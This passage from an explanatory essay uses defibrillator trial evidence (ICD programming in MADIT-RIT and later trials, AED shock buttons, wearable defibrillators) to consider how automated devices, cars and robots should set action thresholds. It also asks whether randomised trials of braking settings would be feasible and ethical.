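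Illness cannot easily explain the difference in deaths between the trial's groups, because random assignment should have balanced it. The recorded false alarms can't explain most of the difference either. Suppose a needless treatment multiplies the risk of death by 2.6. Conventional programming needlessly treated 16 more patients per 100, so with a baseline risk of 3%, it would add about 0.16 × 1.6 × 3, or 0.8 percentage points, to the death rate. The observed gap was 3.4 points. Ruwald and colleagues also found that conventional programming still doubled the risk of death after they accounted for the treatments patients had received. Of the 71 deaths, 23 were not cardiac. Most likely, the high-rate program did save some lives, but chance made the number look larger than it was.

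In a later trial, *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, Schuger, Joung and colleagues compared ICDs that tried one burst of pacing before a shock with ICDs that only shocked. Pacing lowered the rate of first shocks by 28%, but the total number of shocks did not differ significantly. According to Healio (2024), the pacing group had more "storms", or clusters of dangerous rhythms, and more deaths, though the difference in deaths was not significant. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) still supports considering a device that can pace. The trial neither establishes nor rules out that pacing caused the extra deaths in MADIT-RIT.

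### What doctors recommend, and for whom

Other trials have mostly supported longer waits, but found a smaller effect on deaths than MADIT-RIT did. In PROVIDE (1,670 patients), the new settings reduced the death rate by 30% (confidence interval 2% to 50%). ADVANCE III (1,902 patients) compared waiting for 30 fast beats out of 40 with 18 out of 24. The longer wait cut treatments by 37% without a significant change in deaths. An analysis that pooled six studies, including these two and MADIT-RIT, found a 30% lower risk of death, which is a better estimate than MADIT-RIT's 55%.

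The 2015 international guidance that Wilkoff describes recommends that ICDs for primary prevention wait 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats before treating a fast rhythm, and that the cut-off, the slowest rate they treat, be between 185 and 200 beats per minute. At 200 beats per minute, 30 beats take 9 seconds. For patients who have already had a dangerous rhythm, the delay should be the same, but the cut-off should be no higher than 200 and, if doctors know the rate of that rhythm, at least 10 beats per minute below it.

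The evidence for this second group is more limited because it comes from only 477 patients in ADVANCE III. MADIT-RIT also excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation, and the trials included few of the sickest patients. Nobody has studied the effect of combining a long wait with a worn battery, which takes longer to charge the device. Doctors have set even higher cut-offs for children, as high as 230 to 250 beats per minute. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that inappropriate shocks, which had affected 22% of patients, fell rapidly after such changes.

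Copying a threshold from one manufacturer's device to another's can be fatal. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes 10 patients whose ICDs worked normally but failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five died. High cut-offs had interacted with individually reasonable features, such as strict rules for deciding that an episode had ended. Untreated fibrillation despite the recommended settings accounted for 56% of sudden deaths in the study period and 11% of all deaths, though these percentages are based on very few people.

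Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the settings for each manufacturer in response to such reports, but kept the principle that trials should count for more than anecdotes. They point out that doctors record a failure to treat in detail, while a patient spared a harmful treatment never finds out. Relying on case reports alone would therefore push thresholds back down. Wilkoff had accepted the tradeoff in an editorial quoted in Stuart's *AHA*, writing that waiting for certainty would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but better survival overall.

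Factory settings seem to matter more than the guidance. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues studied 4,021 Boston Scientific devices in Italy in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*. Before 2020, eight years after MADIT-RIT, only 0.3% met all the criteria for high-rate programming. The company changed its default settings in June 2020, and the share reached 15% in 2023. Doctors rarely changed a device's settings later. A driver usually has even less say over a car's braking threshold than a cardiologist has over an ICD's settings.

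### Defibrillators with a button

Many public buildings have an automated external defibrillator, which a bystander attaches to someone who has collapsed. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes devices that only advise a shock, which the operator must then deliver, from fully automatic ones that deliver it themselves. Both kinds use software to classify the heart rhythm.

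The usual performance goals come from a 1997 American Heart Association statement by Richard Kerber and colleagues. The software should recognise more than 90% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of rapid ventricular tachycardias. It should withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that do not need one, including a flat line.

These figures would be poor for a device that monitored healthy people all day, but a bystander normally attaches the pads only to someone who is unresponsive, which prevents most false alarms. Suppose a quarter of these patients need a shock, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 100 patients, it would correctly advise about 22 or 23 shocks and wrongly advise about 4, so about 86% of its advice to shock would be right, compared with only 9% of alerts in the rare-hazard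 example.

The button is there so that bystanders can make sure nobody is touching the patient before the shock, which the device can't check. They therefore have information that the device lacks, unlike the Waymo agent who misjudged a school bus. The button adds little to the diagnosis, since most bystanders can't read a heart rhythm.

The check takes time. International guidelines allow a pause in chest compressions of at most 10 seconds, according to *Effects of automated external defibrillators on hands-off intervals in lay rescuers* (Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues, 2022). A common estimate is that survival falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without resuscitation or a shock. At that rate, five seconds of hesitation over the button would lower survival by 0.6 to 0.8 of a percentage point. This loss is small, but stray shocks to rescuers are rare and usually minor, so the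 button has to prevent a fair number of them to justify the delay.

Requiring a rescuer to press a button may not make an external defibrillator safer. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines cite a simulation in which untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic device than with one that had a button. In another simulation, automatic shocks did not make untrained rescuers less safe. The council noted that there were no data from real emergencies. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* tested both kinds of device with 236 people, and 226 delivered a shock without any instruction. Fifteen minutes of teaching made people significantly faster with either device. Training may therefore matter at least as much as whether the rescuer or the device triggers the shock.

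A wearable defibrillator, by contrast, warns the patient and then delivers a shock unless the patient presses a button to stop it. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a European registry of 781 people in which 22 patients used the button to hold off 47 shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the patient did have a sustained ventricular tachycardia but was conscious and well enough to respond. A patient who has passed out cannot press the button, so the shock goes ahead after a brief delay. Whether the patient responds is good evidence of whether the shock is urgent.

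### Whether cars and robots could have such a trial

Random assignment would be technically easy for cars. A manufacturer could randomly assign one of two braking thresholds to each of a million cars with automatic emergency braking and compare the results. This trial would address the dispute between NHTSA and the carmakers over needless braking much better than complaints or track tests do.

Deaths would be too rare to use as the outcome in a similar trial of cars. Patients in MADIT-RIT died at a rate of about 3 per 100 a year, but a million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would be involved in only about 160 deaths a year at the American rate of roughly 13 road deaths per billion miles. By a standard calculation, detecting a 5% difference in deaths between two equal groups takes about 12,000 deaths, or about 75 years of data from those cars. Injuries are roughly 60 times as common,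 so a trial that counted them could detect a 5% difference in little more than a year. With a few thousand driverless taxis, a trial counting injuries would still take centuries if each taxi drove 12,000 miles a year, and a few decades or more at a taxi's usual mileage.

Ethics is the harder obstacle. The patients in MADIT-RIT agreed to take part, and each faced the risks of both needless and missed treatment. Doctors could therefore judge the settings largely by how many patients survived. On a road, a lower braking threshold may protect pedestrians but injure people in the cars behind. A trial could measure both effects but not whether shifting the risk was fair, and the people in the other cars would not have agreed to the trial or the added risk.

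Medical researchers have faced part of this problem, since someone in cardiac arrest cannot consent to a trial either. American rules have allowed some emergency research without individual consent since 1996, provided that researchers consult the community and publicise the trial beforehand, and that the research could directly benefit the participants. When a car brakes needlessly and another runs into it, the second driver gets no such benefit from that stop, though the same driver may benefit from such braking as a pedestrian the next day.

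Still, companies already change how cars behave through software updates, usually without a comparison group, and bystanders don't consent to those either. A randomised comparison would expose no more people to an uncertain setting than a full release would, and would reveal a fault sooner. It is easiest to defend when experts disagree about which setting is safer, and would be much harder to defend if engineers believed some cars were getting the worse one.

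Whether a trial can test a robot's action threshold depends on the harm involved. A company could easily test how often a home robot should ask questions by counting spilled drinks and needless interruptions. Serious injuries would be too rare for a trial to measure. Consent is also a problem, because a factory worker whose employer runs the trial may not feel free to refuse.

Researchers running any such trial would have to choose carefully which outcome to measure. If Moss and colleagues had counted every treated ventricular rhythm as a life saved, the conventional program would have looked more than twice as good as the high-rate one. De Sensi and colleagues describe an earlier trial of ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack, in which deaths from abnormal rhythms fell from 29 to 12 but total deaths hardly changed. Counting every automatic stop for a real obstacle as a prevented crash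 would be a similar mistake in a car trial, because some of those drivers were about to brake or steer away themselves.
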